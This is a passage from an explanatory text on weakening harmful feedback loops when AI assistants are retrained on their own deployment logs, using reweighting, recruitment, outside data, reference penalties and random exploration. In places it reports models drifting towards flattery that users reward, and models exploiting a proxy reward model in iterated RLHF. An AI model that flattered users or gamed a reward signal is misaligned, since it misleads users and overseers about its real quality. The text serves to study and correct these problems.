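If the company has never run a holdout experiment, the auditor can ask whether each record in the deployment log is labeled with the model version that produced it. With those labels and the release dates, the company may be able to reconstruct a comparison from past staggered releases. Without the labels, it can't separate old records by model version, but it can start labeling new ones before the next release.

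## Weakening a harmful loop

The remedy for a harmful loop depends on how the model influences the data. When some users have become rare in the log, it helps to give their data more weight or recruit more of them. When users' ratings keep pushing the model in the same direction, adding data from outside the loop or keeping the model close to a reference model can help. Showing some options at random helps when the model would otherwise never show them and so never get feedback on them. If the cause is a faulty filter, the company should fix it, as Cursor did when it began counting broken commands as failures.

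### Reweighting the log

The cheapest remedy is to give under-represented users' examples more weight in training:

weight = share in the target population ÷ share in the log

In the earlier funnel, health questions made up 20 percent of requests but only 12 of the 312 training examples. Weighting the examples to match the requests would give each health example a weight of 5.2 and each coding example 0.83. This needs no new data, but it reduces precision. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 312 weighted examples are about as precise as 183 unweighted ones, and one mislabeled health example counts as much as six coding examples.

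Reweighting helps only when the model gives the same answer to people who want different things. If the prompts show what each person wants and the model is flexible enough, Hardt's theorem implies that changing the weights doesn't change the trained model. For the same reason, reweighting can't fix a loop that runs through the ratings. For example, if every kind of user rewards flattery, any weighting of their ratings still rewards it.

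Weighting the log also doesn't stop users from leaving. In the earlier example, 40 of an assistant's 100 users wanted long answers (1), 60 wanted short ones (0), and the assistant's answer fell from 0.4 to 0.13 in three rounds. Weighting the log back to 60/40 every time would hold the answer at 0.4. But 0.4 still suits the minority badly, so 36 percent of them would leave each round. After ten rounds fewer than one of the 40 would remain, and once they had all left, there would be no examples from them to weight.

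Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested reweighting on 57,750 comparisons that 1,394 people made between AI answers. They designed a lottery to choose panels of 145 people that matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. One model was trained on everybody's comparisons, with each person weighted by their chance of selection. Another was trained only on comparisons made by one panel drawn by the lottery. An AI judge ranked the models' answers against 75 rules from a representative group of Americans. The weighted model beat an unweighted one 52.0 percent of the time, and the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time.

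Sana and colleagues prove that a panel and weights have the same training objective on average. The panel's apparent advantage in these figures may therefore come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from repeated training on their much smaller dataset, although the ranking held in a test with shorter training. Only 56 of the 145 came from the study's US participants. The method also needs raters' personal details, which few preference datasets include.

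Weights can't be calculated until someone chooses a target population. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats preference training as a statistical problem, describes this choice as the central challenge when raters differ. In the example above, the assistant's answer would be 0.13 if the target is its users after three rounds, 0.4 if it is everyone who was there at the start, and 0.5 if it is an evenly split public. Törnberg and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't let market share, or whoever gives the most feedback, determine the target by default.

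### Recruiting people who are missing

When a group has nearly vanished from the log, the company has to recruit more of its members. Suppose 130 of 1,000 ratings come from people who want long answers, and the target is 40 percent. Reaching the target by recruitment alone would take 450 more ratings from them. With 100 more, the group makes up 21 percent, and a weight of 1.9 makes up the remaining difference. A little recruitment therefore makes reweighting much safer, because no single person has to represent dozens of others.

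The company has to pay the former users who agree to come back, and they may be less annoyed than those who refuse. It also has to tell former users that the assistant has improved, or they will stay away and the company will have to recruit again for the next round. Using rivals' answers instead costs less and worked in simulations by Narang and colleagues, but it doesn't show what former users think of those answers.

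### Adding data from outside the loop

Mixing in data that the deployed model did not influence limits how far a repeated bias can take the model. Take the earlier loop that settled, in which users keep style A 1.2 times as often as the other style and half of every training set is a fixed, evenly split sample. If *p* is A's current share, its next share is:

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1.2*p*/(1 + 0.2*p*)

The fraction at the end is A's share of the answers users keep. Both sides are equal at about 54.5 percent, so A's share settles there. Without the fixed sample, it keeps rising towards 100 percent.

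The same sample also limits how much the model changes when it should. Suppose people's needs shift so that 80 percent of requests call for style A, and the user data reflect this. With half the training data fixed, the model reaches only 65 percent.

| Fixed share of the data | Where a 1.2 preference takes A | Where A ends up when 80% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | towards 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 77.3% | 77% |
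| 25% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 65% |
| 75% | 51.5% | 57.5% |

The shortfall in the last column is permanent unless the company updates the sample. If it replaces a fifth of the sample with new outside data each round, the model catches up in five rounds. But new outside data is hard to find, because even the first-time voters in Chen and colleagues' study had probably picked up expectations from AI models elsewhere. In practice, outside data has to come from people who haven't used this company's recent models, or from checks that don't depend on taste, such as whether code passes its tests.

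Training only on fixed data has another drawback. In *LoopTool* (2025), which trained models to use software tools, repeated training on one fixed dataset stopped helping by the second round and made the model worse after the third. The decline suggested that the model was overfitting and that the dataset was becoming a poorer match for its changing behavior.

### Staying close to a reference model

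Training can also penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. Hardt's theory shows that a strong enough penalty makes a self-reinforcing loop settle if the reference stays fixed. But the penalty also holds back welcome changes. With a penalty of 0.5 in his linear setup, a loop gain of 0.7 falls to 0.47, and a genuine one-point rise in what users want moves the next model by 0.67 points instead of 1.

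A company also has to decide whether each round of training starts from the original model or from the latest one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the two options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, running four rounds of training on a small language model with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they collected new preferences from the larger reward model, trained a small reward model on them, and trained the language model to score well on the small one. The risk was that the language model would learn answers that scored well on the small reward model but poorly on the larger one.

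Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Models that continued from the latest version learned such answers again in the second round and did not recover in the remaining two rounds. Models that started from a point between the original and latest versions improved steadily but had not caught up by the end. But restarting throws away earlier progress and limits how far any one round can go.

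A restart removes only what the new model would inherit directly from the old one. The new log still comes from the deployed model, so a bias in users' ratings can reach the new model too. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained the reward model on preferences from every round. That was safe because their simulated raters never changed their standards. A company with real users would first have to check old ratings against an anchor set.

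### Testing withheld options at random

A coding assistant gets no feedback on the suggestions it would withhold unless the company displays a small random share of them. In the earlier example of an obscure library, programmers would accept 30 percent of the suggestions, but the assistant withholds them because it estimates an acceptance rate below the 25 percent threshold. About 600 displays would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that the true rate is above the threshold. If the company displays 1 percent of these suggestions, the assistant would have to generate 60,000 of them to reach 600 displays, so rare kinds of suggestions need a higher display rate.

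If programmers would really accept only 10 percent, the test shows them 540 unwanted suggestions. The test is still less disruptive than switching off the whole filter, which de Moor and colleagues had to do at JetBrains to get training data for a new one. The company should exclude from the test any suggestions it withholds for safety reasons.

To use the results in training, the company must record each suggestion's chance of being displayed. A suggestion that had a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 100, to make up for the times it was withheld. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) reports that technology firms don't routinely log these probabilities, because calculating them takes a lot of computation when there is a lot of content to choose from. For chatbots, the chance of any exact wording is tiny, so the weights would be enormous. Recording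 how likely the displayed answer was relative to one alternative takes less computation, because it requires analyzing only two answers.

A company can also choose more carefully what to test. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) generated 16 answers to each prompt and had simulated raters compare the two whose comparison was hardest to predict, as measured by disagreement among 100 variants of the reward model. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as 200,000 ordinary ones, though part of the gain came from updating the model after every 64 prompts.

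Real users may be less patient than simulated ones. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023), a study of recommender systems, notes that showing less certain content often lowers engagement in the short term, so a company that judges random display by a two-week test will probably drop it. The benefit comes later, as the system finds more content worth recommending. A theoretical analysis, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), found that the best protection was to keep exploring at random and adding new items, so a single burst of random display is unlikely to be enough.

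The same idea applies to whole models. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) combines a large ordinary log with a small experiment that randomizes which model answers. The experiment stays small because switching models at random disrupts people's use of the product.

### Retraining less often

A bias has fewer chances to compound when the model is retrained less often. At a gain of 1.1 per round, twelve monthly rounds multiply a deviation by 3.1, while four quarterly rounds multiply it by 1.5. But users have longer to react to each version. If that raises the gain to 1.33, four rounds multiply the deviation by as much as twelve did before, so the company needs to measure the gain again on the new schedule.

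Slower releases make the loop easier to see. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) distinguishes slow deployment, in which people adapt to a model before the next one arrives, from rapid deployment, in which they don't. Under slow deployment, the log records people's full reaction. A company can also keep training between releases and ship several updates together. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) cites theoretical work in which separating the pace of training from the pace of change in the data helped learning stabilize.

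A model that is updated less often falls behind its users. In Meta's live test, users engaged more with a model trained on recent prompts than with one trained on older ones. Asghari and colleagues found that retraining after every 25,600 comparisons worked much better than training once at the end. Their simulated raters had fixed tastes, so the experiment measured the benefit of frequent updates but not the harm a loop could do. For Cursor's Tab, fewer releases would also mean fewer training steps, because each step needs data from the newest version.

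### When the loop is welcome

Some feedback loops improve a product. *All You Need Is Logs* (Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues, 2022) describes how JetBrains used programmers' past choices to sort the list of completions in its code editor. In a live test, programmers needed an average of 1.83 typing actions to complete a piece of code, compared with 2.07 when hand-written rules sorted the list. JetBrains has repeated the cycle since late 2020, but the published test compares only one trained model with the rules.

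This loop is fairly safe for two reasons. The model only sorts a list that a separate program produces, so programmers can still choose an option it ranks too low. They can also see immediately whether they got the code they wanted. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found a similar benefit in the laboratory, where models trained repeatedly on earlier versions' correct solutions to planning problems became much better at planning.

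Kongsilp's small models kept improving or held their gains only when failures stayed out of the training data and users could see the outcome. So the first question about a loop is whether users can tell a good result from a bad one. They can usually spot a misspelled variable name, but they often can't tell whether legal advice is good.

Next, the company should look for improvement on a measure that wasn't used in training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that models trained on feedback from real conversations improved on MTBench, a general chatbot test, but not on a harder one. If scores on independent checks of correctness rise along with user ratings, users are probably teaching the model something useful, but if only the ratings rise, the model may just be getting better at pleasing them. The checks should include people outside the current audience, since a model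 can improve for its regular users while getting worse for everyone else.

A feedback loop can also stop being helpful when people start using the assistant differently. Kongsilp tuned one of his models for interpreting users' reactions to mistake at most 3 percent of complaints for approval. When he retrained it without any examples of booking and ordering, it made that mistake on 8.1 percent of complaints about those tasks. A company that interprets feedback automatically should measure this error rate again whenever people start using its assistant for something new.

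### Choosing a remedy

The company can rarely tell from the log alone what caused a pattern, so it needs to check each one further before changing its training. Some of these checks need little new data. GitHub, for example, already tracks how often completions appear, the acceptance rate, and the number of characters that users accept and keep.

| Pattern | Next check | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
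| The same users remain, but their ratings shift | Ask new and returning raters to judge the anchor set again | If ratings of the anchors moved, compare only ratings from the same period. If they didn't, find out how the answers changed, and add outside data if the model is drifting towards whatever earns praise. |
| A group of users shrinks | Contact people who left, and compare departures with those in a holdout group | Recruit missing people, give the remaining ones more weight, and fix the answers that drove the others away. |
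| The acceptance rate rises while suggestions fall | Count accepted suggestions and the code that lasts, and display some withheld suggestions at random | If programmers accept many of the withheld suggestions, keep a small random share permanently and lower the threshold for display. |
| Gaps between successor models grow | Train several successors on groups that used identical models, to see how much they differ by chance | If the gap is larger than chance explains, add outside data or a penalty tied to a fixed reference. If each round starts from the latest model, try restarting from the original. |
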